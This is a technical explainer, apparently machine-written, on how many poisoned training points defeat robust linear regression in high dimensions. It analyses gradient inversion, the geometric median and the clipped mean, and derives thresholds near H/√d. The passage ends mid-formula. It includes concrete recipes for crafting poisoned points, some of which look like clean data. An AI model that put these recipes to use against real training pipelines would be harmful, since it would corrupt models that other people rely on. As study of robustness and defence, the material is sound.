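# How much clean data robust regression needs to resist poisoned training points in high dimensions

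## What does it take for poisoned data to defeat a regression?

Linear regression predicts a number, called the label, from a list of measurements, called features. For example, it can predict the price of a flat from its floor area, age and distance to the nearest station. A model has d parameters, one weight per feature, and it predicts by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Training means choosing weights whose predictions come close to the labels in a set of examples.

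Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of false examples into a model's training set. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues poisoned a regression that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attack changed the predicted doses for three quarters of the patients by 93% on average. Robust regression aims to train a good model despite poisoned data.

The training set contains H clean points and P poisoned ones, for a total of N = H + P, and the trainer cannot tell which are which. The fraction of poisoned points is ε = P/N.

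### Squared loss and gradient descent

Write an example as a pair (x, y), where x is the vector of d features and y the label. A model with parameter vector θ predicts θ·x. The residual is the prediction minus the label, and the squared loss is half the square of the residual. Its gradient, the direction in θ along which the loss rises fastest, is

gradient = (θ·x − y) x,

that is, the residual times the feature vector. Gradient descent starts from some θ, averages the gradients of all N examples, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats until the average is zero. The model where it ends is the least-squares solution.

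Suppose a regression has two parameters, with true weights (2, 1), and three clean points: features (1, 0) with label 2, (0, 1) with label 1, and (1, 1) with label 3. At θ = (0, 0) the residuals are −2, −1 and −3, so the gradients are (−2, 0), (0, −1) and (−3, −3), and their average is (−1.67, −1.33). A step of half that length in the opposite direction gives θ = (0.83, 0.67), and further steps converge on (2, 1).

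Each example's gradient lies along that example's feature vector. The label affects only the gradient's length and which way it points along that line. Much of the later theory depends on this.

### One poisoned point defeats least squares

Suppose an attacker wants training to end at a target model t. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, gives the short proof that a single point is enough, whatever the number of clean ones. It starts from a lemma called gradient inversion: for any model t and any vector g, some data point has exactly the gradient g at t. The point is

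x = g, y = t·g − 1.

Its residual at t is t·g − (t·g − 1) = 1, so its gradient is 1 times g.

Let G be the sum of the H clean gradients at t. The attacker adds one point whose gradient at t is −G. The total gradient at t is then zero, so t minimises the total loss, because squared loss is convex (bowl-shaped). One poisoned point is enough even against a billion clean points, because the lemma supplies gradients of any length. Hoang's proof cancels the average of the clean gradients where it needs the sum, but the result still holds for the same reason.

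In the example above, let the target be (−10, 10). The clean gradients there are (−12, 0), (0, 9) and (−3, −3), which sum to (−15, 6). To cancel this sum, the attacker adds a point with features (15, −6) and label −211. Least squares on the four points then has the unique solution (−10, 10).

A trainer might discard such a point immediately, but the attacker has some freedom to disguise it. For any positive number c, features cg with label t·(cg) − 1/c give the same gradient g. With c = 1/15, the poisoned features become (1, −0.4), no larger than the clean ones, and the label becomes −29. Hoang remarks that bounding the features prevents gradient inversion. This is true for logistic regression, where labels are 0 or 1 and residuals cannot exceed 1 in size, but in linear regression the trainer must also bound the labels. Jagielski and colleagues confine every feature and label to the range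 from 0 to 1. Under such limits, one point can no longer outweigh an unlimited number of clean ones.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this kind of fragility by the breakdown point, the smallest poisoned fraction that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For least squares it is 1/N. Rousseeuw, in *Least Median of Squares Regression* (1984), points out that minimising absolute residuals instead of squared ones does not help: it tames wild labels, but a single example with extreme features still drags the fit along. He also proves a ceiling. When the points are in general position, no regression method that responds consistently to a linear shift of the labels can have a breakdown point above

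(⌊(N − d)/2⌋ + 1) / N,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With N = 1,000 points the ceiling is 49.6% for 10 parameters, 25.1% for 500, and 5.1% for 900.

The reason is easiest to see without label noise. Any d − 1 clean points leave one direction of θ free, so a false model can fit those points exactly and still be arbitrarily far from the true one. If the attacker adds P points that also fit the false model, it fits P + d − 1 points exactly, while the true model fits the H clean points. Once P + d − 1 reaches H, the same data could have come from the false model with at most P points poisoned, and we can't tell from the data which model is true. Each added parameter lets the false model fit one more clean point.

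In a breakdown, the attacker can push the model far away. Arbitrary model manipulation is a stronger failure, in which the attacker can make any chosen parameter vector a stationary point of training. Undefended least squares fails in both ways.

### What the attacker may do

In the attack above, the attacker adds P poisoned points and leaves all H clean points in place. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the training data from one who has only a substitute sample. They also note that earlier work rarely covers cases where more than 20% of the training data is poisoned.

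Strong contamination gives the attacker more power. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines it as letting the attacker inspect N clean points, remove up to εN of them and replace them with arbitrary points. The H = (1 − ε)N remaining clean points are no longer a fair sample, because the attacker chose which to delete.

Huber contamination is a weaker and older model. Each point comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a bad distribution that the attacker fixed in advance. The model is named after the statistician Peter Huber, who studied contaminated normal distributions in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964).

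| Threat model | Sees the clean data first | Can delete clean points | What the attacker writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added points | Depends on the version | No | Features and labels of P extra points |
| Strong contamination | Yes | Yes | Features and labels of the replacements |
| Huber contamination | No | No | One distribution for all bad points |
| Labels only | Depends on the version | No | Labels, with the features left as they were |

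*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) notes that a strong attacker who can corrupt slightly more than a fraction ε of a large sample can imitate Huber contamination at rate ε. Guarantees against the strong attacker therefore also hold under Huber's model, and impossibility results proved under Huber's model also apply to the strong attacker.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that whether the attacker sees the data matters little if polynomial increases in sample size are ignored. An algorithm that withstands an attacker who can't see the data can be made to withstand one who can by running it on a random part of a larger sample. But in their theorem the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original. Some increase is unavoidable, and they cite a result from Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape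 of Robust Mean Testing*, on a problem where n points suffice if the attacker adds data without seeing the sample, but roughly n^(4/3) are necessary if the attacker sees it first. The equivalence is therefore too coarse to settle whether a method needs d clean points or d², and each threshold has to be stated with its own threat model.

An attacker who can change only labels is much more constrained in regression than the table suggests. Such an attacker can stretch, shrink or reverse a point's gradient, but the gradient remains a multiple of the point's feature vector, which the attacker can't change.

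### Rules that limit the gradient

Since the average is what lets one point take over, the obvious repair is to replace the average. A robust aggregation rule takes the N per-example gradients and returns one vector on which a minority has limited influence. Four such rules come up again and again:

- The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to the N vectors. Each vector pulls on it with the same strength, however far away it lies.
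- The clipped mean shortens every vector longer than a set length Δ to length Δ and then averages. No vector can contribute more than Δ/N.
- The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of the first coordinates, then of the second coordinates, and so on.
- The trimmed mean also works coordinate by coordinate. It discards the most extreme values, P of them in Hoang's version, and averages the rest.

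Computer scientists developed these rules for training spread over many machines, some of which might send arbitrary gradients. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in some systems, any gradient attack that converges can be matched by a poisoned dataset that does the same harm. The result covers systems in which each user trains a personal model alongside a shared one, the losses are convex, and enough honest data recovers a user's preferred model. It holds even though poisoning seems weaker than sending arbitrary gradients, since a data point stays fixed during training and its gradient changes with the model.

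When H is greater than P, the geometric median and the clipped mean keep the attacker from setting the aggregated gradient at will, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained model is safe. Training stops at any stationary point, a θ where the aggregated gradient is zero. An attacker who wants the model at t therefore needs the aggregated gradient to be zero there, and a cap on the gradient's length doesn't rule that out.

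The rules also limit the influence of clean data. Under a plain average, clean gradients grow with the distance between the fitted and true models, which is why the single poisoned point had to be so large. A clipped mean shortens a clean gradient of length 1,000Δ to Δ. Whether the geometric median is zero depends only on the gradients' directions, and without label noise a clean gradient's direction stays the same as the fitted model moves away from the true one in a straight line. The clean gradients' combined pull towards the true model is therefore no stronger at distance 1,000 than at distance 1.

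### Random directions in high dimension

The strength of that pull depends on how closely the clean gradients align, and with many parameters they hardly align. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 measures their overlap. It is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. If one vector points along the first coordinate axis and the other points in a random direction, their overlap is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates, one per parameter, add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d, so a typical overlap has size about 1/√d. That is about 0.7 with two parameters and 0.01 with 10,000, where the angle is about 89.4 degrees.

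Suppose the clean features are isotropic, meaning they are distributed the same way in every direction. Clean gradients lie along the feature vectors, so only about 1/√d of a typical gradient's length points along the line to the true model. The rest is perpendicular to that line, in a direction that varies by example, and mostly cancels in the sum. The attacker, however, can write P feature vectors that all point the same way. Hoang puts this advantage at a factor of √d per point, so with 10,000 parameters it takes on the order of a hundred clean points to offset one poisoned point. This is why the threshold for the geometric median and the clipped mean compares d with H²/P². Real features are seldom isotropic, so the factor of √d is specific to this model setting.

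### Three separate questions

A defence can limit how far an attacker can move the model and still leave a large error. Diakonikolas and Kane show this for a simpler task, estimating the centre of a d-dimensional normal distribution with unit variance in every direction. A minority of poisoned points cannot move the geometric median arbitrarily far, but if they all lie on one side, they can shift it by an amount of order ε√d, where ε is the fraction of points that are poisoned. Ignoring constants, ε = 1% and d = 10,000 give an error of 1, which is one standard deviation.

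Errors of order ε, here 0.01, are possible with about d/ε² points. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a method that achieves this by taking one-dimensional medians along a set of directions, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d, so no computer can run it for 10,000 parameters. Even an infinite sample leaves an error of order ε, because an attacker can make two normal distributions with centres that far apart identical by adding suitable noise to each.

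Any defence raises three questions: whether the attacker can put the model anywhere, how large the error is if not, and whether a computer can run the defence in reasonable time. Each has its own sample-size condition. For the geometric median and the clipped mean, the first depends on how the ratio of clean to poisoned points compares with d. For the other two, *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) collects the known figures for regression with normally distributed features of unknown covariance, under strong contamination. About d/ε² points are enough for the best possible error, but in exponential time. The polynomial-time algorithms that come close to that error use about d²/ε². With 10,000 parameters and 1% poison, again ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a hundred million points in exponential time or a trillion in polynomial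 time.

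## How many poisoned points defeat the geometric median and the clipped mean?

Defeating the geometric median or the clipped mean takes roughly H/√d poisoned points, or √H if that is larger, where H is the number of clean points and d is the number of parameters. With a million clean points and 10,000 parameters, about 8,000 poisoned points (0.8% of the training set) can make any chosen model a stationary point.

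Hoang's theorem is a rigorous version of this with larger constants. It applies to gradient descent with the geometric median or the clipped mean, whatever the clipping length Δ, and it has four conditions:

- The clean feature vectors are independent and isotropic.
- The model has at least 1,024 parameters.
- H is at least 6,272 d ln d, where ln is the natural logarithm.
- d is at least 169 H²/P², which is the same as P being at least 13H/√d.

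Under these conditions, for any target model t, with probability at least 1 − 2/d over the clean sample, there are P poisoned points that make t a stationary point. This does not imply that training reaches t.

At the smallest permitted size, d = 1,024, the last condition requires 41 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, and the third requires 44.5 million clean points. With a million parameters, 1.3 poisoned points per 100 clean ones are enough, but the third condition requires 87 billion clean points. The proof uses this minimum amount of clean data to keep random fluctuations small, and a weaker version of the result doesn't need it.

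### Why a robust rule can still return zero

The theorem seems to clash with the geometric median's resistance to any minority of vectors, a classical result that El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, restate. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, put a number on it. If all but a fraction α of the vectors lie within distance R of some point, with α below one half, then the geometric median lies within

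2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) × R

of that point. With α = 1% the factor is 2.02.

This guarantee is too weak to protect the model. Suppose the features are standard normal, the labels have no noise, and the current model is at distance r from the true one. The average clean gradient then has length r and points directly away from the true model, so a step in the opposite direction moves toward it. But a single clean gradient has length about r√d and is nearly perpendicular to the average. R is therefore of order r√d, and the guarantee only places the geometric median within about 2r√d of the average gradient. Zero is only r from that average, well inside the cloud of clean gradients, so the guarantee doesn't prevent an attacker from moving the output to zero and stopping training.

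### When P points can hold a target

Let g₁, …, g_H be the clean gradients at the target t, and let S be their sum after each is scaled to length 1. The first step of the proof is to show that the attacker can make t stationary under the geometric median exactly when the length of S is at most P.

To see why, consider a move of a small distance δ away from zero. It lowers the sum of distances to the clean gradients by at most δ times the length of S, and only a move in the direction of S lowers it that much. Suppose that all P poisoned points have gradient zero at t. The move then increases the distance to each of them by δ, or Pδ in total. If the length of S is at most P, no such move lowers the sum of distances over all points. That sum is convex, so zero is its minimum and the geometric median is zero. If S is longer than P, the poisoned points can't keep the geometric median at zero,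 because each poisoned gradient can offset at most δ of the decrease, wherever the attacker puts it.

The attack is easy because the attacker needs to know neither the clean data nor the true model. To get a gradient of zero at t, the attacker picks any features x and labels them t·x. Hoang points out that the attacker can draw x from the same distribution as the clean features, so that no test on the features alone can tell the two groups apart. The poisoned points are then a noiseless sample from a regression with true weights t.

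In the small example with true weights (2, 1) and target (−10, 10), the three clean gradients at the target are (−12, 0), (0, 9) and (−3, −3). Scaled to length 1, they become (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, −0.71). Their sum is (−1.71, 0.29), which has length 1.73, so the condition requires at least two poisoned points. Two are enough if one has features (1, 2) and label 10 and the other has features (2, 1) and label −10, since both fit the target exactly.

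An attack on the clipped mean can succeed exactly when the sum of the clipped clean gradients at t has length at most PΔ. This bound is necessary because each poisoned point contributes a gradient of length at most Δ. It is sufficient because the attacker can give every poisoned point the same gradient, the negative of the clean sum divided by P, which has length at most Δ and so is not clipped. Gradient inversion finds a data point with that gradient. In the example with Δ = 1, two copies of a point with features (0.85, −0.15) and label −11 cancel the clean sum. Unlike the attack on the geometric median, this one requires the attacker to know the clean gradients at t, because a point with zero gradient adds nothing to the sum.

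In units of Δ, a clipped gradient has length at most 1, so in the estimates below any number of poisoned points that defeats the geometric median also defeats the clipped mean. The number needed is the same for both when every clean gradient at t is longer than Δ. For nearby targets, a large Δ reduces the number of poisoned points the attacker needs. With a million clean points, 10,000 parameters, standard normal features and a target at distance 1 from the true model, clean gradients at the target have lengths around 100, so Δ = 1,000 clips almost none of them. Their sum has a length of about a million, and roughly 1,000 poisoned points can cancel it, compared with 8,000 for a small Δ.

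Hoang also states the theorem for logistic regression. The argument for the geometric median carries over, because an example whose features are all zero has zero gradient at every model. The proof for the clipped mean relies on the gradient inversion lemma, which holds for linear regression but is false for logistic regression, because no example's gradient at t has a dot product with t below about −0.28. The clipped mean with logistic regression therefore needs another argument when the target is far from the origin.

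### The average clean direction is short

The rest of the proof bounds the length of S. A clean gradient lies along its feature vector x, so scaling it to length 1 gives either x/‖x‖ or −x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The label affects only the sign. For isotropic features, x/‖x‖ is a uniformly random unit vector.

The signs depend on x through the residual, and this dependence points training towards the true model. If the signs were coin flips instead, the average of these vectors would be zero. The length of the average equals the average overlap between a signed unit vector and a fixed direction e, the direction of the average itself. Whatever the signs, this length is at most the average absolute overlap, which is of order 1/√d.

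Hoang proves an upper bound of 12/√d. The proof writes the random unit vector as x/‖x‖ with x standard normal, so the overlap is (e·x)/‖x‖. The numerator is standard normal, so its size is usually about 1, and the denominator is close to √d. To control the exceptions, Hoang bounds the probability, for each κ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, that the numerator exceeds κ or ‖x‖² falls below d − κ√d. This probability shrinks like e^(−κ²/8), faster than the overlap can grow, so the terms add up to a multiple of 1/√d. The condition d ≥ 1,024 ensures that a leftover term of e^(−d/256) is smaller than 0.59/√d.

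The bound's constant is 15 times too large, because the average size of one coordinate of a random unit vector is very close to √(2/(πd)), or 0.8/√d.

### The random part of the sum

The expected value of the sum S has length at most 12H/√d. S deviates from its expected value because the sideways parts of the H random vectors don't cancel perfectly.

The proof measures the deviation one direction at a time, using sub-Gaussian variables. A variable X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with parameter s if the average of e^(λX) is at most e^(λ²s²/2) for every number λ. Its large values are then about as rare as those of a normal variable with standard deviation s. Adding H independent copies multiplies the parameter by only √H.

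The proof uses d perpendicular directions, one of them along the average. Hoang shows that in each of the other d − 1 directions, the component of a clean unit vector is sub-Gaussian with parameter 28/√d, so the sum over all H clean points has parameter 28√(H/d). Along the average, the proof uses a cruder parameter of 1 per vector, which gives √H for the sum.

Let κ = 56√(ln d). The deviation has a limit of κ√H along the average and κ√(H/d) in each of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to it, and it exceeds each limit with probability at most 2/d². The chance that it exceeds any of the d limits is therefore at most 2/d, which is the failure probability in the theorem. If it stays within all of them, the perpendicular directions together contribute at most κ²H to its squared length and the direction along the average contributes at most κ²H, so by Pythagoras the whole deviation has length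 at most κ√(2H).

Adding the two parts gives

length of S ≤ 12H/√d + 56√(2H ln d).

If H is at least 6,272 d ln d, the second term is at most H/√d, since 6,272 is 2 × 56². The total is then at most 13H/√d, so the attacker wins if P is at least 13H/√d. Squaring 13 gives the 169 in the theorem.

This bound doesn't depend on label noise. Noise can change a residual's size and sign. Normalising removes the size, and the bound on the average already holds for the worst choice of signs, even one that depends on the features. The same reasoning covers labels that don't follow a linear model, as long as the clean examples are independent.

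### A sharper count

The constants in the theorem come from convenient inequalities. A direct calculation, which is not in Hoang's paper, gives a much better estimate of where the attack starts to work. The calculation assumes Gaussian features and noiseless labels. The squared length of S is the sum of all dot products between pairs of its unit vectors, including each vector with itself. The H products of a vector with itself are all 1. The other H(H − 1) products are between independent vectors, so each has an expected value equal to the squared length of the average vector.

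Without noise, the residual at t is the dot product of x with the difference between t and the true model. Its sign flips every clean unit vector to the same side, the side facing away from the true model. The component along that line is therefore the absolute value of one coordinate of a random unit vector, which averages √(2/(πd)). The sideways components average zero. The expected squared length of S is then about H + 2H²/(πd), and the attacker needs about

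P = √(H + 2H²/(πd)).

Since only directions matter for the geometric median, the formula holds for any isotropic features. It doesn't depend on how far the target is from the true model. For a million clean points it gives:

| Parameters d | Poisoned points needed | Share of H |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79,800 | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 25,300 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 8,040 | 0.80% |
| 100,000 | 2,710 | 0.27% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,280 | 0.13% |
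| 10,000,000 | 1,030 | 0.10% |

As long as d is well below H, an attacker needs a tenth as many poisoned points when the model has a hundred times more parameters. Beyond that range the first term dominates and the number levels off at √H, here 1,000 points or 0.1%, which is the length of a sum of H mutually orthogonal unit vectors. These figures are averages over clean samples, but the length varies little between samples. At 10,000 parameters its standard deviation is about 6, so an attacker with 8,060 points would succeed on nearly every sample.

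With one poisoned point per hundred clean ones, the theorem requires 1.7 million parameters and about 150 billion clean points. By the formula, the same attack works with 10,000 parameters and 27,500 clean points, or with as few as about 6,400 parameters when clean data is plentiful. The theorem's threshold for the number of parameters, d, is therefore about 265 times too high, but it scales correctly, since both thresholds grow with H²/P².

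Hoang concludes from the theorem that secure training at this ratio requires at most 1.7 million parameters. This limit is necessary when there is enough clean data for the theorem to apply, but it is far from sufficient. A model with 100,000 parameters is well under the limit, yet an attacker with 0.3% poisoned data could still hold it at any target.

### Noise helps the attacker

Although noise can't worsen the theorem's bound, it does change the actual number of points, in the attacker's favour. Suppose the labels carry normal noise with standard deviation σ and the target is at distance r from the true model. Noise makes some residuals take the wrong sign, so fewer clean vectors land on the side facing away from the true model. For Gaussian features and large d, the second term under the root shrinks by a factor of r²/(r² + σ²):

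P = √(H + (2H²/(πd)) × r²/(r² + σ²)).

Close to the true model, the noise dominates the signs and hardly more than √H points are needed. Far away it makes no difference. An attacker with too few points for arbitrary manipulation can therefore still hold the model at nearby targets. To find how far this reaches, set a = πd(P² − H)/(2H²) and solve for r:

r = σ√(a/(1 − a)), for a between 0 and 1.

With a million clean points and 10,000 poisoned ones, the attacker can hold the geometric median at any target within 0.43σ of the truth if the model has 1,000 parameters, and within 1.9σ if it has 5,000. At about 6,430 parameters, *a* reaches 1 and there is no longer a limit on how far the target can be from the truth.

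When a is small and P is well above √H, the reach is about 1.25σ(P/H)√d. It grows with the poisoned fraction times √d, as does the shift of the geometric median when it estimates the centre of a normal distribution. For this rule, the error therefore grows steadily with d and then becomes unbounded at the threshold. When σ = 0 there is no gradual stage, and on a typical sample with many more clean points than parameters, the attacker can hold either every false model or none.

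### Targets chosen after seeing the data

The theorem and the formula both assume that the attacker picks the target before seeing the clean sample. An attacker who sees the sample first could search for a target at which S is unusually short, and would then need fewer poisoned points. Other targets might require unusually many points on a given sample, but results on random matrices limit how many.

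Put the H clean feature vectors into a matrix as rows. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For H × d independent standard normal entries, *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010) gives a bound of √H + √d + t on this value, which fails with probability at most 2e^(−t²/2) (here t is just a positive number, not the target). A sum of the feature vectors with plus and minus signs is the transposed matrix applied to a list of H signs, and such a list has length √H. The sum is therefore no longer than about √H(√H + √d). Feature vectors have lengths close to √d, so dividing by √d gives

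length of S ≤ √H + H/√d, approximately.

This holds for every pattern of signs at once, and so for every target and every possible set of clean labels. With a million clean points and 10,000 parameters, 11,000 poisoned points are enough for any target, compared with 8,040 for a typical one. The two formulas never differ by more than a factor of about 1.6, so even if a defender could rewrite all the clean labels to resist one particular target, the attacker would need at most about 60% more points.

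### With less clean data than the theorem requires

Few datasets meet the condition that H be at least 6,272 d ln d. Hoang remarks that the last step of the proof is easy to adapt to smaller H, and that the attack then succeeds if P is at least 728√(H ln d). This threshold grows only with the square root of H, apart from the logarithm, so the poisoned fraction that the attacker needs shrinks towards zero as the dataset and the model grow together.

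The constant, however, seems to be missing a factor of √2. For smaller H, the term H/√d is at most 56√(2H ln d), so the two parts sum to at most 13 × 56√(2H ln d). The constant should therefore be 728√2, or about 1,030. The boundary case H = 6,272 d ln d confirms this, because the two conditions should agree there and the theorem's requirement of 13H/√d equals about 1,030√(H ln d).

With either constant the remark has little practical use. For the poisoned points to be a minority, H must exceed 1,030² ln d, which is more than seven million clean points even for the smallest permitted model. Keeping the two terms of the bound apart does better. The attack succeeds with the theorem's probability whenever P is at least

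12H/√d + 79.2√(H ln d),

with no lower limit on H. For a billion clean points and a billion parameters this gives 1.2% of H, while the corrected remark gives 15%. The direct formula gives 0.004%, or about 40,000 points. Most of the remaining gap comes from allowing for a bad deviation in each of the d directions separately, which also produces the logarithm. Computing the squared length as a whole avoids both, because large deviations in a few directions are averaged out by the rest.

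### Averaging in batches first

When single gradients are so poorly aligned, a natural fix is to average some of them before taking the geometric median. Chen and colleagues analyse this method, which divides the gradients into k batches, averages each batch, and takes the geometric median of the k averages. Their setting is training spread over many machines, which also covers poisoned data when each machine holds one example.

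The method provably works if the number of batches, k, is somewhat larger than 2P and the batch size, N/k, is at least a constant times d log(N/k). For linear regression with standard normal features and noise, gradient descent then approaches the true model to within an error of order √(dk/N). The theorem guarantees accuracy, but only for small models. With 1% poison, a batch can hold at most 50 points, so even if the unspecified constant were 1, the theorem would apply to models with only about a dozen parameters.

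Chen and colleagues note that using more batches tolerates more bad machines but gives a larger error, though they say this trade-off may be an artefact of their proof. Under arbitrary manipulation, using more batches does tolerate more bad machines. Without label noise, the average of a batch of B clean gradients at distance r from the true model has a component of length r towards that model and a sideways component of about r√(d/B). Batching therefore improves the alignment by a factor of about √B until B approaches d. But it also divides the number of vectors by B, and a single poisoned point can control the average of its whole batch.

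With a million points, 10,000 parameters and batches of 100, there are 10,000 batch averages, and each has only a tenth of its length along the useful line. About 900 poisoned points in separate batches can then hold the estimate at any given target, compared with 8,000 when the geometric median acts on single gradients. However, each poisoned point must cancel the gradients of the clean points in its batch to bring the batch average to zero at the target, so the attacker must know those points and which batch they are in.

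## Does training actually end at the attacker's model?

Training does end at the attacker's model with the clipped mean. With the geometric median, the outcome depends on the features the attacker chooses for the poisoned points. If these points look like clean ones, the attacker's model is a stationary point, but training is unlikely to end there unless there are as many poisoned points as clean ones. If their features all lie along one line, about H/√d poisoned points, or √H if that is larger, can be enough to bring training to the attacker's model.

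The difference arises because training may not converge to a stationary point if it starts elsewhere. A ball placed on a hilltop stays there, but a small push sends it rolling away. Hoang's theorem shows only that training stays at the target if it starts there. The calculations below, which are not in Hoang's paper, show where training goes from other starting points. They assume isotropic features and, except where stated, noiseless labels.

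### The clipped mean descends a convex loss

Clipping an example's gradient, r x for residual r, to length Δ gives the same result as limiting the residual to size Δ/‖x‖ and leaving the features alone. Write τ = Δ/‖x‖ and consider the loss

r²/2 if |r| ≤ τ, and τ|r| − τ²/2 otherwise.

This is the Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. Its slope is r up to the threshold and stays at τ or −τ beyond it, so its gradient in θ is the clipped gradient. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) states this identity and credits Song and colleagues (2020) with the more general result that clipping the gradients of any generalised linear loss, such as the logistic loss, gives the gradients of another convex loss.

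Training with the clipped mean is therefore ordinary gradient descent on an average of N Huber losses, each with its own threshold. That average is convex, so every stationary point is a global minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches a global minimum from any starting point.

In the small example with true weights (2, 1), target (−10, 10), Δ = 1 and two copies of the poisoned point, the Huber losses of the five points sum to 22.9 at the target and 27.7 at the true model, so minimizing the total loss favors the target over the true model.

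If the examples with unclipped gradients at t have features that span all d directions, the loss curves upwards in every direction, so t is the only minimum. Otherwise the loss can be flat around t, and training may stop slightly away from it. Each clean residual must have the same sign throughout the flat region as it does at t, so when there are many more clean points than parameters, the region is small, roughly d/H times the distance from t to the true model. A distant target also takes time to reach, because no step can be longer than Δ times the step size.

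### The geometric median lowers a different loss

Let U be the sum of all N gradients after scaling each to length 1. Each example contributes x/‖x‖ with the sign of its residual, so U is the gradient of

L(θ) = sum over all examples of |r|/‖x‖.

This is a weighted absolute-error loss. Each term is the distance from θ to the nearest model that fits the example exactly.

Training with the geometric median doesn't follow U, but every small step still lowers L:

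1. Let G be the geometric median of the gradients at θ, and suppose it is not zero. The sum of distances to the N gradients is then smaller at G than at zero.
2. That sum is convex, so it starts to fall as soon as one moves from zero towards G. If the model fits no example exactly, a short move ηG lowers it by about η U·G, so U·G is positive.
3. A training step changes θ by −ηG. Since U is the gradient of L, the step changes L by about −η U·G, which is a decrease.

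An example that the model fits exactly has zero gradient. The move in step 2 raises its distance by η‖G‖. The training step in step 3 raises its term in L by η|x·G|/‖x‖, which is at most η‖G‖, so L falls in this case too.

If training ends at a model that fits no example exactly, U is zero there and the model minimises L. A model that fits some examples exactly can be stationary without minimising L, because under the geometric median those examples resist moves equally in all directions, while in L they resist only the part of a move that lies along their features.

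### Poison that looks like clean data

Hoang suggests that the attacker draw features from the clean distribution and label them with the target model t. In that case, t is stationary once P reaches the length of S, where S is the sum of the clean gradients after each is scaled to length 1.

The average of L over random features shows why this is not enough. The overlap between a random unit vector and a fixed direction has average size a = √(2/(πd)), so a clean point contributes a times the distance from θ to the true model θ*, and a poisoned point contributes a times the distance to t:

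average of L(θ) = a (H‖θ − θ*‖ + P‖θ − t‖).

Moving a distance s from t straight towards θ* changes the loss by a(P − H)s. If P is smaller than H, the loss falls all the way to the true model, where it reaches its minimum. With a million clean points and 10,000 parameters, about 8,040 poisoned points make the target a stationary point, but it takes a million to make it a minimum.

The same is true in the small example. With the two poisoned points whose features are (1, 2) and (2, 1), L is 23.1 at the target and reaches its minimum, 9.4, at the true model. At (−9.9, 9.95), near the target, the geometric median of the five gradients is about (−0.028, 0.024). A training step moves in the opposite direction, which takes the model further from the target.

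With ample clean data, training from a typical start should therefore end at the true model, even though the target is stationary. Label noise weakens this protection only slightly. If the noise has standard deviation σ and p = P/H, then for large d the target minimises the average loss when its distance from the true model is at most

σp/√(1 − p²).

With one poisoned point per hundred clean ones, that is 0.01σ, regardless of the number of parameters. The factor of √d that makes high-dimensional poisoning so effective is gone, because it came from poisoned features that all point the same way.

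### Poison along one line

Suppose instead that all P poisoned feature vectors are parallel to S, with labels that fit t exactly. A small move away from t then raises the poisoned part of L by P times the size of the move's component along S, and lowers the clean part by at most ‖S‖ times that size. So t minimises L exactly when P ≥ ‖S‖, which is also the condition for t to be stationary.

In the small example, two points with features (−1.71, 0.29) and label 20 do this. They leave L at 23.1 at the target but raise it to 26.7 at the true model.

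*Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models* (Mizera and Müller, 1999) gives a criterion that explains both thresholds. It applies to absolute-error regression when the features are fixed and the attacker sets the labels. A group of points can push the fit arbitrarily far if, for some direction v, they contribute at least half of the sum of |x·v| over all points. In L, every feature vector effectively has length 1. Poisoned points with random features have the same average |x·v| as clean ones, so they must make up half of the data. Poisoned points along v have |x·v| = 1, while clean points average 0.8/√d, so 0.8H/√d poisoned points are enough.

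Training with the geometric median may stop before it reaches the target t, even if t minimises L. If the poisoned points have parallel features, every model on the plane through t perpendicular to those features fits them exactly. S has about the same length at all of these models, so when P exceeds that length, nearly all of them are stationary. Training stops where it first reaches the plane, which can be far from t.

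An attacker who knows where training starts, which is often at zero, can correct for this by adding P copies of a single point. The point's feature vector is parallel to the line from the starting model to t, and its label is the value t predicts. At any model on this line, all the copies have the same gradient q, which is also parallel to the line. The geometric median equals q whenever the sum of the unit vectors from q to the clean gradients has length at most P. If q is much shorter than the distance to the true model, this sum is almost the same as S, whose typical length doesn't depend on where the model is. Slightly more than 8,040 copies therefore make the geometric median equal q at every step, and training moves straight to t.

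The attacker keeps q short by giving the copies short feature vectors, which makes training slower. The attack also becomes harder if the line passes close to the true model, where the clean gradients are short too. But the attacker doesn't need to know the clean data or the true model.

The threshold of roughly H/√d points therefore still holds, but the attacker can't reach it with statistically indistinguishable features, because thousands of parallel feature vectors are detectable. With 10,000 parameters and every feature vector scaled to length 1, a typical direction holds 0.01% of the total squared length, and this attack raises one direction's share to about 0.8%.

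### The same rules in classical statistics

Statisticians began to study estimators of this kind in the 1970s. An M-estimator chooses the parameters that minimise a sum of losses, one per residual. Huber's version for regression applies the same threshold to every example. *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (2026) points out that this limits the residual but not the feature vector that multiplies it. *Robust Linear Regression* (Yu, Yao and Bai, 2014) therefore gives Huber's version a breakdown point of 1/N, the same as least squares.

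Generalised M-estimators also reduce the weight of points with long feature vectors. In the form named after Schweppe, the estimate solves

sum of w ψ(r/(wσ)) x = 0,

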